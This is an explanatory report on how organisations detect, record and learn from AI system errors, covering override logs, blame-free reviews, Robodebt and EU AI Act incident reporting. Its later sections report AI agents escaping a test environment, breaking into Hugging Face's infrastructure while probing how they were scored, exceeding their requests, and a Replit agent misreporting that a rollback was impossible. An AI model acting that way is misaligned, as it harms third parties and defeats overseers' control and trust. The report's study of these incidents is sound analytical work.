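A staged release limits the damage from errors that the tests miss. The department could let the new version draft 5% of its 2,000 weekly approvals, check all 100 properly, and keep the old version for the rest. If the update causes a new error in 1% of drafts and reviewers catch 80% of errors, the department needs about 375 drafts, or nearly four weeks, for a 95% chance of catching at least one. With a larger first stage, the department would find the problem sooner but expose more payments to it.

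### Planning changes to medical software in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer of medical software normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the software's safety or effectiveness. But under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews certain future changes when it authorises the software, and the manufacturer can then make them without another application.

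The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled software, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. The first describes the planned modifications. The second explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test its performance and release the update, and sets the criteria that the new version must meet. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control those risks.

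For example, a company whose software detects fractures could plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. If the new version failed a test in the plan, the company could not release it under the plan. Using the same software to detect tumours would be a different intended use and would need a separate application.

This approach suits changes that a manufacturer can foresee, but it is less useful for an unexpected failure, when nobody yet knows what has to change. The accounts department could use the same idea by deciding before an update which tests the new version must pass. That makes it harder to excuse a bad result once everyone wants to resume work.

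### When only the supplier can change the model

Most organisations that use an AI system cannot retrain its model, so they depend on the company that controls the model to change it. They can still do most of the correction themselves, because stopping the system, finding the affected payments and telling the suppliers do not require access to the model.

A supplier may respond to a mistake by restricting the product for all customers. Figma disabled a whole design feature after it repeatedly produced close copies of Apple's Weather app. Microsoft limited the length of sessions with its Bing chatbot after some conversations turned hostile. Such measures can be quick, but they affect customers who had no problem. A supplier may also refuse to fix a mistake. Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI would not correct or delete a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT had given for a public figure.

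A useful error report gives the supplier the exact input and output, the time, the model version and the instructions in use, so that its engineers can try to reproduce the error. While waiting for a fix, the customer can add a check outside the model or remove a permission. The accounts department can catch most duplicate payments with a simple comparison against the ledger, without a better model. An error of judgement in a long document is harder to catch with a rule, so a person may have to check every document or write them without the system.

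Suppliers also release updates that their customers did not request. If the contract allows it, the current version can stay in use until the new one has passed the department's regression tests. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so the department should ask how much notice it will get. If notice is two weeks and its staged release takes four, it will have to switch before it has finished testing, or process some invoices by hand in the meantime.

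## Recording mistakes and learning from them

An organisation needs records kept over months, not a single repair, to tell whether its checks are getting better or worse. It has to interpret the records carefully, because people can record only the errors they notice.

### What a falling error count can mean

Suppose the accounts department's reviewers check the riskiest 900 drafts each week. In spring those drafts contain 30 errors, and the reviewers catch and record 24. By autumn they record 12. The AI system may have improved, or the reviewers may have become less careful. The error log would look the same in both cases, but many more wrong payments would go out in the second.

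| | The AI system improved | The checks got weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 900 drafts | 15 | 30 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 40% |
| Errors recorded | 12 | 12 |
| Errors that escape | 3 | 18 |
| Errors found by auditing 300 approved drafts | about 1 | about 5 |
| Seeded errors caught, out of 50 | about 40 | about 20 |

The department can tell the two apart with an audit, in which someone other than the first reviewer picks approved drafts at random and rechecks them. The table assumes that the auditor also catches 80% of errors. Auditing 300 drafts takes 30 hours, which the department could spread over five weeks.

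The department could also use seeded errors. With 50 of them, the margin of error is 11 to 14 percentage points, so the department could easily distinguish a detection rate of 80% from 40%, but not from 75%. It could then estimate how many errors the drafts contained by dividing the number of recorded errors by the detection rate. For example, if reviewers record 12 errors and catch 40%, there were about 30.

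An audit can reveal kinds of error nobody expected, which seeded errors cannot, but the auditor may miss the same hard cases as the first reviewer.

A rising count is just as ambiguous, because the department may have added a better check or made staff more willing to report.

### What a useful record holds

A log entry that reads "duplicate payment, corrected" is enough to count the error but not to learn from it. For the €14,200 payment, a fuller record might look like this:

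| What to record | Example | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| The input | The resent invoice and the ledger as it stood that day | Somebody can try to reproduce the error |
| The system's version and instructions | The model version, the prompt and the matching rule | IT staff can find other drafts from the same setup |
| What the reviewer saw and decided | The draft without the ledger, approved | The owner can tell a careless check from one that could not have worked |
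| How somebody found the error | The supplier called three weeks later | The department learns which checks work and how long they take |
| Who was affected | The company and the supplier | Somebody can contact them |
| The repair | Money returned, matching rule replaced, date of the next test | Somebody can later check that the fix has lasted |

Software should save the first two automatically, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them a month later. People have to supply most of the rest, and they will skip a form that takes 20 minutes. The department could ask for two sentences when somebody catches an error and complete the record only for errors that were serious or recur. Detailed records of reviewers' behaviour can feel like surveillance, so the department should decide in advance who may read them and for what purpose.

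### Override logs and near misses

An override is a person's decision to reject or change what an AI system proposed. Many organisations record the final decision but not the disagreement, according to Kaan Esendemir, an enterprise architect interviewed in People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* If a log shows only that a company did not pay an invoice, nobody can tell whether the system recommended holding it or a manager rejected a recommendation to pay. An override log would record the system's recommendation, the manager's decision and reason, and what happened afterwards.

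The article suggests choosing three kinds of consequential decision and counting how often reviewers overrode the AI system in the past six months. A count of zero might mean that the system made no errors, but it might also mean that reviewers are approving outputs without reading them, lack the confidence or permission to disagree, or are correcting drafts without recording the changes.

Finding no overrides in the log is more surprising when the reviewer has read more drafts. If 2% of drafts are wrong and she catches 80% of the errors, she should override about 1.6% of all drafts. She would have a 20% chance of overriding none of 100 drafts, but less than one chance in a thousand of overriding none of 500. After 500 drafts without an override, the department should suspect that the error rate is lower than it believed, the checks are weaker than it believed, or the log is incomplete. Auditing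 the reviews or planting errors in the drafts could show which.

Counts above zero need the same caution. Spanish police use a system called Viogén to score the risk of repeated domestic violence, and an external audit found that officers followed its recommendation 95% of the time. In a brief cited by People Managing People, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for EU institutions, accepts that the officers may have had good reason to trust the system but questions how independently they were judging.

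The same brief describes a case with better evidence that disagreement was suppressed. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined the support they received. Advisers were officially allowed to override the category, but they had too many cases, too little training and no guidance on when an override was justified. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because overrides attracted their superiors' attention. A low override count in those offices would have been poor evidence that the algorithm was right.

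An organisation should not set a target for overrides, because people also overrule AI systems that are right. The log has to record which overrides turned out to be correct.

A correct override is usually a near miss. In the spring example, reviewers caught 24 errors and six got through, so near misses made up four-fifths of the errors the department could have studied. But some near misses never reach the override log. A clerk might notice the same invoice in two emails and delete one before the system reads it. A near-miss report would record what she saw, what could have happened and why she noticed.

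People are more likely to file such reports if it can't hurt them. In US aviation, NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. An accounts department could similarly have someone outside the management chain receive the reports. It should not treat the number of reports as a measure of how often near misses happen, because that number also depends on how willing people are to report them.

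### A blame-free review, step by step

A blame-free review tries to explain how an error happened without deciding whom to punish. For the duplicate payment, it could work as follows:

1. Somebody who does not manage the people involved leads the review. She promises that nobody will use it for discipline, and refers any sign of deliberate wrongdoing to a separate process.
2. She builds a timeline from the logs before she interviews anyone, because people's memories change once they know the outcome.
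3. She asks each person what they saw, knew and expected at the time. The manager explains that her screen did not show the ledger and that 300 drafts were waiting.
4. IT staff run the invoice through the saved version of the system several times to see whether the error recurs. They don't rely on the system's own explanation, which can be wrong.
5. The group asks of each suspected cause whether removing it would have prevented this error, and whether it would have prevented others in the log.
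6. The owner chooses the changes and gives each one a deadline and a person responsible for it.
7. A few weeks later, somebody plants new duplicates to see whether reviewers or the new rule catch them.

Even in a blame-free review, the finance director, as owner, is accountable for the result and has to make sure the changes happen. The department also has to keep the promise in the first step. If it disciplines the manager for what she admits in the review, her colleagues will say less in the next one.

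Reviews also take time that people could spend on checking, so the department should reserve full reviews for serious errors and recurring ones.

There is good evidence that reviewing past work can help. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* and found that people who took part in debriefs performed about 25% better on average than those who did not. The debriefs covered human work, and many followed training exercises or simulations, so the benefit for errors involving AI could be larger or smaller.

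### Does a better error culture lead to more reporting?

Psychological safety is a shared belief that people can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake, without being punished or humiliated. The psychologist Amy Edmondson, whose definition most researchers use, linked it to recorded errors in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), a study of drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected the better-led teams to make fewer errors, but they had higher rates of detected errors. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, found that staff in units with high rates discussed mistakes more openly.

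Edmondson concluded that members of open teams were more willing to report errors, not that they made more errors. The study covered only eight units, so other differences between them could explain the result. Still, it measured errors that hospitals had detected, and it is a reason not to rank teams by their error counts.

Even with a reporting system, people may fail to report most errors. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department compared hospitals' incident reports with an independent examination of patient records. Staff had not reported 86% of the harmful events, partly because they did not realise they should. A clear list of what to report might solve that problem, though psychological safety would not.

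A team can discuss its errors openly without recording them, and may then lose the lessons when people leave. *Understanding Error Culture in Veterinary Medicine* (Montag, Kleinsorgen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 205 veterinary support staff in German-speaking countries. Although 76% said their team discussed and analysed errors openly, 81% said their workplace had no structured reporting system, and only 5% knew that it had one.

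In a survey that did not concern AI, about 69% of respondents always or mostly felt safe speaking up about errors, and 16% admitted concealing one. The true figures may be worse, because the researchers recruited partly through a social media initiative on error culture, whose followers probably care more about openness than most staff do.

Recent surveys on AI measure attitudes and intentions. In *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 162 nurses at nine Shanghai hospitals, all of whom had used an AI system that recommends how urgently to treat each patient. Nurses who felt they could question the system or report concerns without blame had more favourable attitudes towards using it (a standardised coefficient of 0.40), and those with more favourable attitudes had a stronger intention to keep using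 it (0.63).

Jiang and colleagues did not count overrides or error reports. Nurses who felt safe might have questioned the recommendations more often, or they might have liked the system and accepted more of them. The nurses answered all the questions in one survey, so a generally positive mood could have raised several scores at once.

For *When artificial intelligence becomes a job resource*, Liu, Tian and Chen (2026) surveyed workers twice, 20 days apart. Using AI was more strongly associated with confidence, optimism and similar resources among workers who thought their organisation handled errors constructively. Those resources were associated with more innovative behaviour. These findings may be a good reason for organisations to improve how they handle errors, but they are not evidence that people reported more errors.

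An organisation could measure reporting more directly by planting errors for reviewers to find. If reviewers reject 40 of 50 planted errors but write near-miss reports for only ten, they are good at detecting errors but bad at reporting them. After changing how it treats people who report, the organisation could repeat the test and see whether the number of reports rises.

### Complaints, appeals and Robodebt

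People affected by a decision often know things that no internal reviewer does, such as what they earned in a particular fortnight. Their complaints can reveal errors that every internal check missed, if someone looks for the cause as well as settling each case.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented example of an organisation failing to learn from its mistakes. Between 2015 and 2019, the government department that paid welfare benefits used the scheme to recover money it believed it had overpaid. The department compared people's annual income in tax records with the fortnightly income they had reported while receiving benefits. It had made similar comparisons for years, but staff had normally investigated a discrepancy before claiming a debt.

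Robodebt automated much of that investigation. Through the system, the department asked people to explain the discrepancy. If they did not reply or could not provide evidence such as old payslips, the system spread their annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result. It applied an arithmetic rule that officials had chosen and, unlike modern AI, did not learn from data.

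The rule gave wrong results for people whose income varied. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and then claimed benefits for 13 fortnights in which she correctly reported no income. Averaging her income over the year made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 in each of those fortnights, so the department could claim back benefits to which she was entitled. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would have missed the error.

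In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement between the government and people affected. He found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

Appeals had exposed the fault years earlier. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income alone could not prove a debt, and he later reached the same conclusion in other cases. The department did not challenge his rulings in a higher court, but it kept using averaged income alone to claim debts from other people. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The government did not concede the point until November 2019, in the Federal Court.

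Because the rule was fixed, one successful appeal should have been enough to identify every debt calculated the same way. A language model's errors vary more, so one successful appeal may be less help in finding other wrong decisions. An organisation would have to both search for similar cases and audit a random sample.

### Why appeals undercount errors

An error shows up as a successful appeal only if the affected person notices it, decides to appeal and wins. For example, if 60% of affected people noticed the error, 40% of those appealed, and 70% of the appeals succeeded, the organisation would see about 17 successful appeals for every 100 errors.

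Appeals are more likely to miss some errors than others. Someone who is ill, does not speak the language well or has lost her payslips may be less likely to appeal, and may also be the person the error harms most. People also rarely appeal against errors in their favour. A supplier who receives €14,200 twice might not report it.

If 40% of appeals succeed, the error rate among all decisions is probably much lower, because people who believe a decision is right seldom appeal. Random audits, such as those that check US food assistance payments, avoid this bias because they sample from all decisions, including those nobody appealed.

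### Learning from other organisations' mistakes

A department can also learn from errors made elsewhere. It can use public collections such as the AI Incident Database, from which Wang and colleagues drew their 695 cases, to look up how similar systems have failed and test its own for the same weakness. However, these collections contain few near misses and often lack the instructions or software version needed to reproduce an error.

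Mandatory reports could fill some of those gaps. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. Suppliers must report as soon as they establish that the system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than these deadlines:

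| Incident | Deadline after the supplier or the organisation using the system becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report may be incomplete. The supplier must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, because a hasty fix could destroy evidence.

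The reporting deadlines in Article 73 of the EU AI Act start when an organisation becomes aware of a serious incident, so an organisation that does not look for errors may never have to report one. Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance* summarises advice from Spain's AI supervisory agency that would reduce this problem, including regular tests of a system's accuracy after release. Article 73 also does not require organisations to report near misses, because an incident is serious only if it leads to actual harm or a breach of the law.

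Lawyers may disagree about when the duty begins. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the postponed dates in December 2027 and August 2028. However, the amended Act postpones only the sections that define high-risk systems and set most of the duties for them. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. This may make little practical difference until the definition of a high-risk system also applies.

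The European Commission's guidance on serious AI incidents is also unfinished. The Commission published a draft in September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), and Latvijas Banka still lists it as a draft. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that an incident or malfunction could include a misclassification, a significant fall in accuracy, downtime or unexpected behaviour.

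Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes one system causes one event. They describe pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other until prices rose, without anyone coordinating them. Each supplier might truthfully report that its own system had worked as designed.

Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

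### Outside investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) say in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to EU regulators. They argue that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

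Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). As with a complaint, the harmed party noticed the problem first: Hugging Face had detected the attack before OpenAI identified its cause.

OpenAI published its report in August, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how the agents had worked together. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. Protecting the answers better would therefore not remove an agent's reason to investigate the scoring.

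Outside investigators have less reason to protect the company's reputation and may notice things its staff take for granted. But in a voluntary investigation they depend on the company for records. Public authorities have stronger powers. For high-risk systems, the AI Act gives them full access to the supplier's documentation and the data it used for training and testing, and access to the source code if the other evidence is insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

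## What intuition and ethical judgement add to error management

In most of the examples so far, people have caught, repaired and answered for the AI system's mistakes. Some people think this cannot change, because an AI system lacks intuition and ethical judgement and so can never be a full member of the team. Cui and Yasseri (2024) hold a version of this view in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*. They write that AI lacks people's deep conceptual and emotional understanding, and that it cannot make ethical decisions because it lacks intentionality, care and responsibility. By contrast, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* that organisations get too little out of AI agents because many people hesitate to accept them as genuine team members.

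The disagreement matters in practice because an organisation that relies on a person's intuition or conscience as its last safeguard needs to know whether she can exercise it in her job.

### What a good colleague does about errors

Suppose a human clerk drafts the payment approvals. She notices that the €14,200 invoice looks familiar and tells the manager she isn't sure about it. When she discovers that she let a duplicate through last week, she reports it herself. If the finance director asks her to backdate an invoice to make the quarter look better, she refuses. She also knows that careless work could lose her a promotion or her job.

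*Ten challenges for making automation a team player* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) sets out what people need from each other to work together. They must agree to work together, often without saying so, and the paper calls this agreement the Basic Compact. They must be able to predict one another's actions, and to redirect one another when conditions change. They must also maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share. Under the Compact, members correct mistaken shared beliefs when they find them, and anyone who can't or won't continue tells the others. During an Army exercise the researchers observed, an important event appeared on a shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to make sure.

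Automation can break the Compact even while it does its job well. If ice builds up on an aircraft's wing, the automation can correct for the uneven lift without the crew noticing. When it nears the limit of what it can correct, the crew may take over too late or unprepared. Similarly, an invoice system that quietly fills in missing order numbers could hide a growing problem with a supplier's records.

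In 2004 Klein and colleagues saw no automation, existing or on the horizon, that could enter fully into the Compact. They thought some agents might eventually join a team as a young child or a novice does. Agents have since improved, and Lou and colleagues describe current ones as able to plan, explain their output and revise their own work. But they also list differences between agents and people that affect errors. An AI agent may stay compliant in a conflict and may give users the answer they seem to want. If the manager writes "this is a new order, isn't it?", a clerk who remembers the first invoice would probably contradict her, whereas a system that agrees would make her more confident in a mistake.

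Omissions can also harm a team. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence*, had 126 young adults plan and write material for an astronomy column with a human or an AI partner. Omissions by the AI partner lowered participants' trust in the team, and lower trust was associated with poorer communication and performance. The researchers scripted much of what the AI partner wrote, so the experiment shows how people react to omissions but does not measure how often AI systems make them.

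Good design can give an automated agent part of what it needs to be a teammate, even if the agent has no intuition or conscience. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, name two basic requirements: people must be able to see what the agent is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it easily.

### Intuition as recognition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements are often wrong. Gary Klein, who led the paper on automation, studied experts whose intuition served them well. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they both adopt Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings up something stored in memory, and that memory supplies the answer.

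In one example, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues, some not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

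This kind of intuition develops only when the environment contains valid cues, which are reliable signs of what is happening or about to happen. People also need enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

On this definition, AI systems already have part of intuition. A model trained on mammograms learns to recognise patterns from many examples, and in the Swedish screening trial radiologists found more cancers with AI support than without it. To catch errors, an organisation needs this recognition, whether or not a feeling of unease comes with it. The claim that AI lacks intuition is therefore too broad, although a good clerk recognises several things that an AI system may not.

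The most obvious thing people add is local knowledge that nobody has written down. A manager may know that a supplier's new bookkeeper sends every invoice twice because she distrusts email. The AI system can't use this information unless someone provides it. The department could do that for the bookkeeper, but experts often can't list the cues they use, as the nurses' case shows. Interviews drew out the nurses' cues, and researchers used them to create a training programme for new nurses. An accounts department could interview its best reviewers about errors they caught and put the cues into the system's instructions or, better, into a fixed rule.

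It is less clear how well AI systems notice that something is missing or out of place. Kahneman and Klein regard recognising that a case fits no familiar pattern as a sign of real expertise. The AI reviewers that Litvak tested were weak at spotting deletions, and at Brookhaven it was the scientist who noticed that the measured points were too far apart. These two examples are limited evidence about particular systems, and later models may do better.

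AI systems can also express certainty when they are wrong, as Replit's agent did when it told Jason Lemkin that a rollback would not work. People's confidence, too, is generally a poor guide to whether they are right, because a correct intuition feels the same as an incorrect one. But weather forecasters and engineers tend to know the limits of their expertise, which Kahneman and Klein link to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error.

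### When a reviewer's hunch deserves trust

Human intuition fails where feedback is poor or misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues to confirm it but didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them, which made his predictions come true and increased his confidence.

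They also cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with those of statistical formulas or other mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. People do worst compared with the rules when the cues are either weak or very strong. A formula can detect weak patterns and apply them consistently. Very strong cues make the task so predictable that people fall behind only because their attention occasionally lapses.

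A simple rule that compares supplier, amount and date is well suited to finding duplicate payments, because fatigue does not affect it. It is less clear whether detecting fraud is better suited to rules or to human judgement. According to Kahneman and Klein, an auditor may be good at checking what customers owe but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Professionals are often expert at some of their tasks and not at others, and neither they nor the people observing them can easily tell which are which.

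The accounts manager gets little of the feedback that intuition requires. If she approves a wrong payment, she may hear about it three weeks later or never. Seeded errors would help, because she would learn at once whether she had caught them.

She could also test her hunches by noting each draft that makes her uneasy and then checking the ledger. If 15 of 100 such drafts turn out to be wrong, when only 2 in 100 are wrong overall, her unease is worth acting on even if she can't explain it. If only 2 or 3 are wrong, her unease is almost no help in finding errors.

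Teams can use a method called the premortem to draw on intuition before anything goes wrong. The leader describes a plan and asks everyone to imagine that it has failed disastrously. Each person spends two minutes writing down why, and the leader reads out a reason first. People seem to produce more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain, and the exercise gives doubters permission to speak. An accounts department could run a premortem before it installs a new version of its invoice system.

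### Giving a sound moral answer

"Ethical judgement" can mean giving a sound answer to a moral question, acting on that answer within one's authority, or being answerable for the result. People rarely need to separate these because a conscientious employee does all three, but an AI system can do some without the others.

Suppose a small supplier asks for early payment because it may otherwise go bankrupt, but company policy is to pay after 60 days. A language model can write a thoughtful answer, and readers may prefer it to an expert's. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

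These ratings measure how good the advice seemed to readers. Fluent writing may have raised them, and nobody has an agreed list of right answers to compare the advice with. Still, they are evidence against the claim that a model cannot produce moral reasoning that people respect.

Models' answers can also depend on the wording of the question. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave the same dilemmas to models and to people. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. Most models, unlike the people, also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced, and newer ones may be more consistent.

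People are inconsistent in a different way from AI models. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment that built a statistical model of how each of 29 clinicians diagnosed patients. The statistical models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because each clinician judged similar cases differently. Averaging several people's opinions reduces that variation, but asking an AI model the same question ten times would not remove a bias towards "no".

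An organisation can easily check for this bias. For example, the accounts department could ask the system both "should we pay this supplier early?" and "should we make this supplier wait?" If the system answers "no" to both, a person should decide. Consistent answers would show only that the wording made no difference, and the advice could still be wrong.

### Acting within one's authority

An AI agent can give a sound answer and still act improperly. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, the most common failure was that the agent went beyond the request. This happened in about 38% of both low-autonomy and high-autonomy incidents, but nobody knows how often it happens in ordinary use.

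Developers have reported serious cases of their own. For instance, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have taken their task too far, since METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. An employee equally eager to do well would usually know not to break into another firm.

A department therefore can't assume that a system will respect limits while it works just because it answers ethical questions well. The department has to test what the system does under realistic conditions, with tempting shortcuts available, and restrict its permissions in case the tests missed something. Klein and colleagues add that organisations can set policies that limit an agent from outside, without changing its code or needing its cooperation.

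Acting ethically sometimes means refusing an instruction. If the finance director tells an AI system to backdate an invoice, it may refuse, or it may comply because nothing in its instructions forbids backdating. A refusal is useful only if somebody hears about it, since a system that silently skips an improper invoice would leave the director free to find another way. The Compact requires an agent that is unwilling to take part to signal this. The department could send every refusal to someone outside the director's control, such as an internal auditor.

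Automation can also remove people who might have refused to take part in wrongdoing. When ten clerks process invoices, a fraudulent scheme needs the cooperation or silence of several of them, but if one system does the work, the director may need only her own password. The protection lost depends on whether the clerks would have objected, and many employees go along with improper instructions. Even so, an organisation that replaces the clerks should also replace the safeguard, for instance by requiring a second person to approve changes to the system's instructions.

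### Being answerable for the result

The claim is strongest on responsibility. Besides identifying the cause of a mistake, holding someone responsible means that they can be called to account and can lose something, such as money, reputation or a job. The prospect of that loss makes people more careful, and the loss itself shows those who were harmed that somebody takes the wrong seriously. An AI system has no money, career or freedom to lose. It can produce an apology, as Replit's agent did, but it loses nothing by doing so. Lou and colleagues likewise conclude that AI cannot be entirely responsible for its decisions, which leaves it unclear how a team should share responsibility.

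One reply is that an organisation can achieve most of the purposes of a sanction in other ways. The owner of an AI system can change, restrict or withdraw it to stop it from repeating a mistake, which may be more reliable than threatening an employee with punishment. The company can compensate the people it harmed, as the tribunal ordered Air Canada to do. Teams also include people who do not fully answer for their own work. For example, a senior doctor answers for much of what a medical student does on a surgical team. On this view, somebody in the team has to be answerable, but not every member does.

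The reply works only if that person exists. Withdrawing a system punishes the people who depend on it, and if none of them had the authority to prevent the mistake, the organisation has only shifted the blame. Unlike the software, the medical student can also feel remorse and will one day be accountable for her own patients.

An AI system can therefore do much of a team member's work on errors, but today it cannot take a full member's share of responsibility. This has little to do with its accuracy. A system could detect more errors than anyone in the department and still need a human owner, who need not be the person best at finding errors.

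### Which cases should go to a person

These differences suggest sending a case to a person when she knows something the system doesn't, or when she has had enough feedback on similar cases to learn from them. A payment dispute with a supplier she has dealt with for ten years meets both tests. A person should also decide when the system's moral advice changes with the wording, and when an irreversible action could seriously harm someone. In the last case, the affected person may deserve someone who can answer them, even if the human decision is no more accurate.

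To pass on the right cases, the system has to signal doubt. Many systems do this with a fixed threshold, for example by flagging any draft with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. Klein and colleagues warn that rigid thresholds make an agent speak up too often and too soon, or too little and too late. Part of the trouble is that a fixed threshold ignores what an error would cost. By the earlier rule for deciding when a check is worth its cost, the system should flag a draft when

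p > c ÷ (d × K),

where p is the chance that the draft is wrong, c is the cost of a check, d is the reviewer's detection rate and K is the cost of an error that escapes.

Suppose a check costs €5, the reviewer catches 80% of errors, and the department could not recover a wrong payment. Checking a €14,200 payment is then worth the cost if the chance of error is above 5 ÷ (0.8 × 14,200), or about 0.04%. For a €14 payment, the threshold is about 45%. With a fixed threshold of 5%, the reviewer would not be alerted to a large payment with a 1% chance of being wrong, but would be interrupted to check a small one with a 10% chance.

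This works only if the system's estimates are roughly right, which the department can test. If the department collects 200 drafts that the system rated as 10% likely to be wrong, about 20 should be wrong. If 60 are wrong, the system is overconfident and the department should not rely on its estimates to decide which drafts people see.

An AI system also has to be selective about when it expresses doubt. If it flags 200 of 2,000 drafts and these contain 24 of the 40 errors, a flagged draft is wrong 12% of the time and an unflagged one 0.9% of the time. If every draft carries the sentence "please verify this information", the reviewer can't tell which ones to check. A reason for the doubt is more useful than a number alone. If the reviewer reads "The company paid this supplier the same amount 21 days ago", she knows what to check and can compare it with the ledger.

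### Why approval alone may add no judgement

A person adds judgement only if her decision sometimes differs from the system's and is better when it does. Suppose the system sends a manager 100 doubtful draft payments, 12 of them wrong. If she approves them all, 12 errors go out, as they would have without her. If she rejects 15, nine of them wrong, she also delays six correct payments. Her contribution is the benefit of stopping the nine errors minus the harm of delaying the six correct payments.

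A reviewer learns very little from approving an AI system's drafts, because she sees the system's answer before forming her own and seldom finds out which of her approvals were wrong. Intuition develops poorly under these conditions, so she may be no better at judging drafts after ten years of approving them.

The department could ask the manager for more than a signature. For a disputed invoice, the system could show her the evidence that it is a duplicate and the evidence that it is a new order, then ask her which it is without recommending either. She would have to think about the case, and the log would record her own decision. This takes longer, so it is better suited to the doubtful drafts than to all 2,000.

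### Does routine AI use weaken people's skill?

Sending the hard cases to people works only if they can still handle them. They may lose that ability if an AI system takes over the work that kept them in practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths before they become cancerous.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks possible polyps on the screen. The centres used it only on certain dates, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 examinations from about the three months before the system arrived with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after.

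They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth. This differs from the detection rate d because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctor missed. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

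Before AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of patients when they used AI and 22.4% when they did not. Someone who compared only the two later figures would conclude that AI had raised detection, and would miss the fall from the earlier rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in randomised trials of AI may likewise come from doctors doing worse without it.

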